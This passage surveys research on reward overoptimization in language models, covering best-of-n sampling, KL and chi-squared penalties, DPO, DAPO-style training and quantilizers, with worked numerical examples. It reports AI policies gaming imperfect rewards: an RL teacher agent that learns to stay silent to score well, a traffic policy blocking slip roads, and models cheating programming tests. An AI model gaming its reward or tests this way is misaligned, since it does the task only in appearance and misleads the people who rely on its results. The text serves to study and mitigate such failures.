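Gao and colleagues interpret part of the gap between proxy and gold scores as regressional Goodhart and the β term mostly as extremal Goodhart. As an example of the extremal kind, a proxy might learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, then keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent normal noise can't make the gold score fall, but heavy-tailed noise can, and the researchers accept that a different noise distribution could explain the fall.

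Their formula also suggests a remedy for reinforcement learning. If developers replace the reward model with a freshly trained one k times at equal distances, V should rise by a further β · d · log k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it assumes that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add up.

### What a gold model cannot show

One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As n grew, a small proxy picked these answers:

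| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge, which best-of-n selected at n = 10, but the gold model gave its highest score to the pothole answer. Results for a single question are noisy, so this is weak evidence about the average curve. It shows, however, that the gold model is also a proxy and can score a worse answer higher.

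Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not capture differences between the labels and what people want, such as when labellers prefer an answer that only looks right. The proxy and the gold model may also share errors. If both score confident answers too highly, selecting for confidence raises both scores, and the gold curve shows no harm. True quality could therefore peak earlier than the gold score does. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do.

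### Coverage and a pessimistic alternative

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze the choice of n mathematically. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses. Let C measure how poorly the base policy covers the responses of some good policy. C is the ratio of a response's probability under the good policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the good policy's responses. If the good policy picks evenly from the best tenth of the base policy's output, C is 10.

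For V between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, best-of-n falls short of the good policy by at most

C/n + ε · √n.

The first term reflects the risk that n draws contain no good response. The second reflects errors in the scores. Since selection can make any response up to n times as likely, it can also multiply the mean squared error by up to n. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is:

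| n | Too few good responses, C/n | Selected errors, ε · √n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are worst cases, so the loss may be much smaller, but Huang and colleagues construct problems in which it does grow in proportion to √n. They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss much below ε · √C, or about 0.03 here, while best-of-n with the ideal n can guarantee only about 0.1. Its guarantee is weaker because a larger n finds better responses but also makes it more likely to select one that the reward model overrates.

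Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates these jobs. It multiplies each response's probability under the base policy by

max{0, (score − λ)/β},

where β sets the strength of the penalty and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the curves.) Suppose the base policy has four equally likely responses, with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and β is 0.2. Then λ is 0.4. The two lowest responses get no probability, the third gets 25% and the best gets 75%. With β = 1, all four remain possible, and the best gets 39%.

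To apply the rule, the algorithm estimates λ from n draws, then goes through draws one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. The multiplier can't be much larger than 1/β when scores lie between 0 and 1, so drawing more responses improves the estimate of λ without making the selection stricter. With the right β, the method achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor, but choosing that β requires ε and C, which developers usually don't know.

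Huang and colleagues tested both methods with 8,192 draws on school and university questions. This table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Mistral-7B, on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Reward model | School maths, best-of-n | School maths, pessimism | Advanced maths, best-of-n | Advanced maths, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −12 | +4 | −20 | +10 |
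| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +22 | +25 | +47 | +46 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +58 | +57 | +133 | +130 |
| ARMO-RM, about 8 billion | +64 | +53 | +102 | +91 |

Across all the tests with this many draws, best-of-n did worse than the base model in nine of eleven cases with the smallest reward model, though only five of those nine drops exceeded twice the margin of error. It did better than the base model in all 33 cases with the three larger ones. The same n can therefore be too large for one reward model and safe for another. The reward models also differed in their training, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

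The comparison favours pessimism where the reward model is poor, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but left n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when they tune n too. They attribute this to the questions having only right and wrong answers. The best policy then raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as any method in that case.

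### Finding the best n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which V falls while the proxy score keeps rising. According to its theorem, as n grows, V either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so it may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper calls this result "inevitability of reward hacking", but the first case allows for reward models that more optimization never exploits.

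The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose a response is good if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The highest-scoring response is then good 61% of the time with three draws, 5% with 50 draws and almost always with 10,000, so V rises, falls and rises again as the number of draws grows. For best-of-n, the single-peak claim does hold if V rises and then falls just once as the proxy score increases.

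In that simpler case, we can calculate how the threshold depends on the size of the flaw. Suppose V equals the percentile u for most responses but falls linearly to zero over the highest-scoring ones.

| Share of responses with misleading scores | Best n | V at that n | n at which V is no better than a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 0.72 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 44 | 0.96 | About 1,600 |
| One in a million | About 1,400 | 0.999 | About 1.6 million |

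Making the flaw a thousand times rarer, from 0.1% to one in a million, raises the best n only about 32-fold, while the number of draws at which all the benefit is lost rises a thousandfold.

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the threshold from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the n at which a slight increase in n would leave average V unchanged. This requires access to V for at least one round of calibration. They suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as judge, but then the choice of n depends on how accurately that model estimates V.

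HedgeTune also works for soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one, with each response's probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0 all responses are equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three responses score 0.5, 0.7 and 1 and λ is 5, their chances are 6%, 17% and 77%. A developer can draw many responses and still limit the optimization pressure by lowering λ.

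A third version, best-of-Poisson, sets the number of draws to one plus a random Poisson variable. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest that could achieve the same average proxy score.

To test hedging, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower V. From about 50 draws, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on a larger model's preferences, with some of the labels flipped. Hedging prevented the decline in these tests too, but some of the proxies were so poor that it was best to ignore them and sample from the base policy.

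### Expected reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal when judged by win rate, which is how often its response beats one from the base policy, counting ties as half a win.

The two papers also measure the reward model's error differently. Huang and colleagues use squared error. Multiplying every score by ten changes this error but not which response best-of-n picks. Sriraman and Block use the share of random pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order. They argue that this is closer to how developers train reward models, and that win rate is more meaningful when nobody observes a numerical V.

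Best-of-n can have a high win rate and still lose most of the available value. Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it reverses the order of the top 5%, so it gets only 0.25% of random pairs wrong. With unlimited draws, best-of-n returns the worst response in the top 5%. That response still beats 95% of the base policy's responses, which is a nearly perfect win rate. But if the best response is worth ten times as much, best-of-n has lost 90% of the value it could have had.

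The theorems don't contradict each other, since they concern different questions. Win rate suits a chatbot if all that matters is which answer people prefer. It is a poor measure when a few responses can do great harm, because a medical summary that recommends a fatal dose counts as one loss, the same as a summary that is slightly clumsy.

In both papers, too large an n leads to reward hacking. Sriraman and Block therefore penalize a policy for any probability it gives a response above M times the base policy's probability. If M is 100 and the base policy gives a response a probability of 0.001, the threshold is 0.1, so a new policy that gives it 0.3 is penalized for the excess of 0.2. Sriraman and Block prove that, with a well-tuned penalty, their method is optimal by win rate and its performance does not decline as n grows. They also prove that inference-time pessimism can do arbitrarily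 worse than their method by win rate. Here too the disagreement is about the measure, because pessimism protects expected reward, and a policy can give up some expected reward to win more comparisons.

### Ensembles and imperfect verifiers

Another remedy is to improve the score by using several reward models. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), with a gold-model design like that of Gao and colleagues. They scored each response by the lowest score from several reward models, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement, and found that this nearly eliminated the decline under best-of-n. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), however, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the reward models sometimes shared errors.

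Suppose that a given reward model overrates one response in 1,000, but every model in an ensemble overrates only one in 100,000. With 1,000 draws, the chance of getting at least one overrated response is 63% for the single model and 1% for the ensemble. With 100,000 draws, it is 63% for the ensemble too. The ensemble allows 100 times as many draws for the same risk, but the number of draws must still be limited.

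For code and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, such as a set of tests that a program must pass, and sample until something passes. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) that this can't raise accuracy indefinitely unless the verifier is perfect. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 28% of its programs pass, and 20/28, or 71%, of those are correct. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but the chance that a passing program is correct stays at 71%. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt would do better.

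A pass-or-fail verifier gives every passing program the same score, however misleading the program is, so accuracy levels off instead of falling. Extra attempts can still do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. Suppose the model solves half of its problems 50% of the time and the other half never, and the tests again accept 10% of wrong programs. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, the average result is 0.18 with one attempt and peaks at 0.24 with three. By 20 attempts it is negative, because the model has found a wrong program that passes for most of the problems it can't solve.

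### How many draws are too many

The most recent measurements come from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who asked how the amount of preference data limits the useful size of the search. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The number of comparisons is M, and p is the chance that any given response is relevant to a new prompt. They prove that no method can gain more than

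σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, the second quantity in the brackets is 6.4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 1,600 draws. Drawing more doesn't raise the ceiling, because the comparisons contain too little information to tell the best responses apart. The theorem doesn't predict that V will fall, because the ideal proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected V given the data, and optimizing that score harder never lowers expected V. The decline comes from the difference between this ideal proxy and the reward models people actually train.

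Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score. A straight line in √log M fitted these peaks very well. For the smallest proxy, its R² was 0.992, but a line in log M reached 0.990, so that proxy's results hardly distinguish the two forms. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies.

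Under either form, extra data helps slowly, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the labels. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the preferences came from a gold model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

The value of n at which quality starts to fall depends on the scorer. With a seriously flawed scorer, quality can start to fall within tens of draws, as in the test where Khalaf and colleagues reversed the top 5%. With the three better reward models that Huang and colleagues tried, 8,192 draws still gave better answers than one draw, though a smaller n might have done better still. A company that shows each doctor the best of sixteen summaries applies only 1.8 nats of pressure, but if its reward model has the simple kind of flaw in the table of misleading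 scores, sixteen is already past the best n when the flaw affects more than about 0.75% of responses.

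## Penalties for moving away from a base policy

Best-of-n sampling can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the base policy. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and has no such limit, so developers who train a language model against a reward model often subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence from the base policy. This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward model learns from people's judgements.

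### The penalized objective and its solution

Let π₀ be the base policy. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

The coefficient β is the price of one nat of divergence. Goldilocks' Law used the same objective, with λ equal to 1/β.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective. This requires U(y) − β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] to be the same for every response y, so

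π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the base policy with each response reweighted exponentially by its score.

Suppose the base policy writes an ordinary summary 90% of the time, a good one 9.9% of the time and a bizarre one 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3.

| β | Ordinary | Good | Bizarre |
|---|---|---|---|
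| No limit (base policy) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 76% | 23% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3% | 96% |

Maximizing the penalized objective is still an argmax, but over probability distributions instead of single responses. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) includes an identity showing that a policy's score falls below the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the best policy. The objective therefore has only one best policy, and optimizing harder brings the trained policy closer to it. That policy spreads its probability over multiple responses because the penalty lowers the score of policies that put all their probability on one.

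The penalty is infinite if a policy gives any response that the base policy never produces, so it rules those responses out. It restricts rare responses much less. If the penalty is limited to 1 nat, a policy can give a response that the base policy produces one time in a million up to 9.5% of the time. If the limit is 10 nats, it can do so up to 76% of the time.

### Four theorems about tails

Whether a small budget is safe depends on how high the rare scores are. Kwa and colleagues prove four theorems about the KL penalty.

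By Theorem 1, if a distribution has a heavy tail and a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean while its KL divergence from the first is arbitrarily small. By Theorem 2, if the tail is light, a limited divergence allows only a limited gain in the mean, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

The proof of Theorem 1 makes enormous values slightly more common. Suppose the chance that U exceeds t is 1/t² under the base policy, so a score above 1,000 turns up once in a million responses and averages 2,000. A new policy raises that chance to 0.005 and otherwise behaves as before. The average score rises by about 0.005 × 2,000 = 10, and the cost is

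0.005 · log(0.005/0.000001) + 0.995 · log(0.995/0.999999) ≈ 0.04 nats.

If U had a standard normal distribution instead, the largest gain for d nats would be √(2d), or about 0.27 here. With the heavy tail, the same gain gets cheaper as the threshold rises:

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it under π₀ | Raised to | Cost in nats | Gain in average U | Largest gain if U were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
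| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.005 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.27 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.000005 | 0.00007 | 10 | 0.01 |

If the heavy tail comes from an independent error and V is standard normal, the policy in the middle row raises average V by only about 0.00001. For a heavy-tailed score, Z is infinite for every β, so the reweighting formula does not apply and the objective has no maximum.

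Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, which generate text one token at a time. Each token only adds to the text, and the score depends only on the finished text, so a model can reproduce any reweighting of whole texts by adjusting its token probabilities. If scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, some policy has an extremely high average reward and almost no KL divergence from the base policy. If V is light-tailed, Theorem 2 then implies that such a policy achieves almost no more V than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

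Theorem 4 covers the favourable case. If V and the error are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, the best policy's average V grows without limit as β approaches zero. The proof also needs V and the error to be independent, as the paper's discussion acknowledges. If both are standard normal, β = 0.5 raises average V by 2 with a divergence of 4 nats from the base policy, and a smaller β raises it further. An exponential tail counts as light, but it makes Z infinite once β is small enough, so the theorem needs lighter tails than its wording suggests.

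### Tests of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues then scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

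Samples of this size provide little information about one-in-a-billion responses, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.2, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, so Llama would practically never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. For these models, the search did not find the low-divergence route to high reward described in Theorem 1.

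The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a stronger search might find worse ones. A light-tailed score also suggests that the error is light-tailed but doesn't prove it. Even where there are exploits that incur little penalty, the theorem doesn't imply that training will find them, because they are only one family of high-scoring policies. The researchers suggest a bounded reward as a safeguard, but this can create a new error if the goal itself has a heavy tail. For example, an agent that trades shares would ignore the difference between large and ruinous losses if its reward couldn't fall below a fixed minimum.

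Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as optimization increased, which independent light-tailed errors can't cause. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the errors are not independent, because the features a reward model overrates may themselves make a response worse. They conclude that the KL term alone can't account for the success of RLHF so far.

### Penalizing the states a policy reaches

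In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) say a proxy U looks reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with V over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and they call such a proxy r-correlated. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for an r-correlated proxy achieves less V than the base policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. But a policy trained to maximize average speed blocks the slip roads, so traffic already on the motorway moves freely while everyone else waits indefinitely.

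Their main theorem limits how far V can fall. Let ΔV and ΔU be the changes in average V and U relative to the base policy, and let σ_V and σ_U be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the ratio of each state-action pair's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's states and actions, minus 1. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a policy that gains one standard deviation on the proxy must gain at least half a standard deviation of V. If χ² is 4, the lower bound for the same proxy gain is −0.25 standard deviations, so V may have fallen.

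This penalty differs from the usual one in two ways. First, it compares how often the policies reach each state, whereas the usual penalty in RLHF compares the actions they choose in each state. In a simulator of diabetes care, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response and stops, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

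The second difference is how steeply the penalty rises. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. If a response becomes 1,000 times more likely, the logarithm is only 6.9. In the heavy-tailed example, raising a one-in-a-million chance to 0.005 gives a KL divergence of 0.04 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 25, and the chi-squared value stays the same however high the threshold is.

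A chi-squared budget limits the gain in average U to σ_U · √χ², provided that σ_U is finite. A 1/t² tail is just heavy enough to make σ_U infinite, so a more elaborate policy can still raise average U past any fixed limit, though only very slowly. With a 1/t³ tail, σ_U is finite and the limit holds.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. They used a second network to estimate the divergence between visited states. The table gives the median V over five runs, and higher is better. Values can be compared only within a row.

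| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

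Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the base policy. The ordinary KL penalty prevented this in every case, but allowed no real improvement in glucose control or the pandemic simulator. In RLHF, the advantage of the chi-squared penalty was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on visited states did best, at −10.24, so comparing states seems to matter more than the choice of divergence.

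These figures use the best coefficient for each penalty, which the researchers could find because they had access to V. A designer without V would have to estimate r to set the coefficient the theorem recommends.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

If π is the best policy for some score under the KL-penalized objective, then that score must be β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses this to train the policy without a reward model, adjusting it until these implied scores agree with people's choices between pairs of responses.

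Overoptimization can occur even without a separate scorer to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on a summarization task, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each trained at seven values of β. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. At low β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest models deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the least prone to overoptimization.

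The paper attributes this to a loss function that constrains the policy too little. Suppose the data contain two responses to a prompt, each preferred once, and no examples of a third. DPO then requires only that the first two remain equally likely relative to the base policy. A policy that writes each half the time satisfies this, and so can one that nearly always writes the third. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved probability onto sequences absent from the data.

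Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this setting and that a different algorithm could learn a better policy from the same data. Their method replaces the logarithm in DPO's implied score with the probability ratio plus its logarithm, which is equivalent to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL one. If scores lie between 0 and R and the penalty has weight β, the best KL-penalized policy can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under the base policy, while the combined penalty limits this to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

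They illustrate the difference with four responses. The base policy writes a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses have a chance of 0.5% each, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. A fourth, worth 0, makes up the remaining 49%. (These percentages are for 100 training comparisons.) About 13% of the time, neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner can't tell which is the good one. If it guesses wrong, the two penalties give very different policies at β = 0.1:

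| Penalty | Chance of the safe response | Chance of the overrated response | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of either (base policy) | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

Choosing β more carefully improves the results of the KL penalty, but it still can't raise average V above about 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the combined penalty.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound on their method's loss relative to any chosen policy. The bound is proportional to √(C/N), where N is the number of comparisons and C is the coverage measure from the best-of-n bound, applied to that policy. As with pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, the data need to cover only one good policy. However, the best β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance, and their bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

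### When the base policy is an imitation

All these penalties rely on the base policy being safe. In practice, the base policy is a model that imitates people, and a careful imitator assigns some probability to things those people would never do, because its data can't rule them out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that reinforcement learning can exploit this probability.

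Suppose a trusted person never takes some action and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times. The KL divergence from person to imitator is only 0.001. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly receives no penalty, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns some weight to every computable hypothesis about the person, with more weight on simpler ones. One hypothesis is that the person behaves normally until some new kind of event occurs and maximizes U from then on. Past data can't count against this hypothesis, because it makes the same predictions as the ordinary one until the event. If describing the switch takes 30 extra bits, the imitator gives this hypothesis at least 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the ordinary one. A policy that follows it therefore incurs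 a penalty of about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it keeps maximizing U.

More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The theorem shows only that such a policy fits within the budget, and it concerns an ideal imitator that cannot be computed.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's total KL divergence from the base policy over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed limit.

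With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply at a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so continuing used almost no more. The agent also changed the line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

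A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to settle on behaviour that the base model shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers responds to a student with repeated silence, so they think the agent moved further from real people than from the base model. That is a guess about the training data, but the experiment does show that a policy can change a lot while the penalty per token stays small. When they lengthened the conversation without raising the total budget, silences became no rarer with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

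One proposed base policy is more cautious. It keeps several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the policy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.9, so the agent asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time. As long as one of the models is correct, an agent that stays close to this policy is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the trusted person. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of this policy for large language models.

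### Training recipes without the penalty

In October 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all cutting-edge language models as KL-regularized. Five months later, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training models to reason that has no KL term. They argued that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

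Their recipe modifies GRPO, a method that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. One of the changes is to remove the KL penalty from GRPO's objective. The changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 50%. The published comparison adds the other changes one at a time but never tests removing the penalty by itself, so it doesn't show whether removing it helped.

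*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, also explicitly drops the KL term. The objectives in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), which is about understanding short video dramas, have no KL term either. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that without the KL penalty a model may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text.

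These are open research projects, so they are weak evidence of what the largest laboratories do. The DAPO team complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had not published key details of how they trained their reasoning models.

Several other features of such recipes can limit extreme behaviour, and the most important is probably the reward. *DAPO* replaces the reward model, which the team considered too easy to exploit, with a rule that gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise. The team also rewrote its 17,000 problems so that every answer is a whole number, which a program can check reliably. No response can score above 1, which rules out failures that depend on heavy-tailed rewards, and a strange correct answer earns no more than an ordinary one.

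Like the imperfect tests in best-of-n sampling, a pass-or-fail reward is only as reliable as its checker. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem 0.1% of the time and cheats the tests 1% of the time. If training keeps only the responses that pass, in their original proportions, 91% of the final responses are cheats. The KL penalty would offer little protection here, because it penalizes a shift toward the more common cheats less than a shift toward the rarer solutions.

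Clipping limits how fast the model changes. Once a token has become 1.28 times as likely as it was at the start of a round, DAPO stops rewarding further increases until the next round. The usual limit is 1.2, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a higher limit helps preserve variety in a model's outputs. But each round starts from the updated model, so increases can compound. A token that starts with a 1% chance could reach 85% after 18 rounds. Clipping therefore can't replace a penalty for moving away from a fixed base policy.

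The model also has to produce a response before training can reinforce it. DAPO samples 16 responses to each of 512 questions per round, or 8,192 responses. A response with a chance of one in a billion would appear about once in 120,000 rounds. As in best-of-n sampling, this limit protects against exploits that the model would have to find in a single step, but not against those it can reach through small steps that each earn a higher reward. A pass-or-fail reward provides fewer such steps.

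DAPO limits response length directly, by reducing the reward as responses grow beyond 16,384 tokens and stopping generation at 20,480. A reward for correct answers alone would not penalize length. Stopping training early also limits the total change in the policy, whatever the reward. DAPO's experiments measured accuracy on mathematics problems with reliable answers, so they can't show which of these limits would still work if the checker had a flaw the policy could exploit.

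## Quantilizers and other rules that stop short of the maximum

The limits in recipes like DAPO apply to training. A designer can also change how the finished agent chooses, so that it no longer takes the highest-scoring option. The simplest such rule is satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough.

### Satisficing and the cauldron

One version of satisficing puts the limit in the goal itself. Yudkowsky's cauldron-filling agent still had a reason to go to extremes under such a limit, but raising its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.0009 to its expected utility, so a small penalty would remove the incentive. With a penalty of 0.001 for each extra agent it built, it would stop at 99.9%. But the designer would need to penalize every extreme measure, because the agent would still take any that carried no penalty.

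A bounded reward therefore weakens the incentive to go to extremes without removing it. A comment on *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by the AI researcher Ryan Carey, gives a human example. Suppose schools pay teachers by their students' test scores, and teaching to the test raises scores but harms learning. If pay stops rising above a pass mark, a good teacher who expects to reach it has little reason to teach to the test, but a weak teacher still does.

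The other version limits how the agent chooses. The agent accepts any plan above a threshold but has no rule for choosing among them. In the disk-space example, this let a maximizing step elsewhere in the agent select the plan that floods the room. A satisficer might also build a maximizer, because handing the job to one is an acceptable way to reach the threshold.

### How a quantilizer chooses

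In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that does specify how to pick among the acceptable options. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions of a base policy by U and draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. It imitates the base policy when q = 1 and becomes an argmax over everything the base policy might do as q approaches zero.

Suppose that people asked to fill a cauldron carry buckets 80% of the time, use a hose almost 20% of the time, and flood the room one time in a million. The proxy ranks flooding first and the hose second. An argmax agent always floods the room. A 0.01-quantilizer uses the hose 99.99% of the time and floods the room 0.01% of the time.

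The general bound takes two lines to prove. Let π₀(a) be the base policy's probability of action a, π(a) the quantilizer's, and c(a) the harm the action does, which is never negative. The quantilizer drops some actions and divides the probability of the others by q, so π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q for every action. Therefore

E_π[c] = Σₐ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ π₀(a) · c(a) = E_π₀[c] / q.

If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million choices, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the disaster would be. MIRI gives the example of an AI meant to cure cancer, whose proxy gives a high score for lowering cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. People would hardly ever try that, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would rarely do it either.

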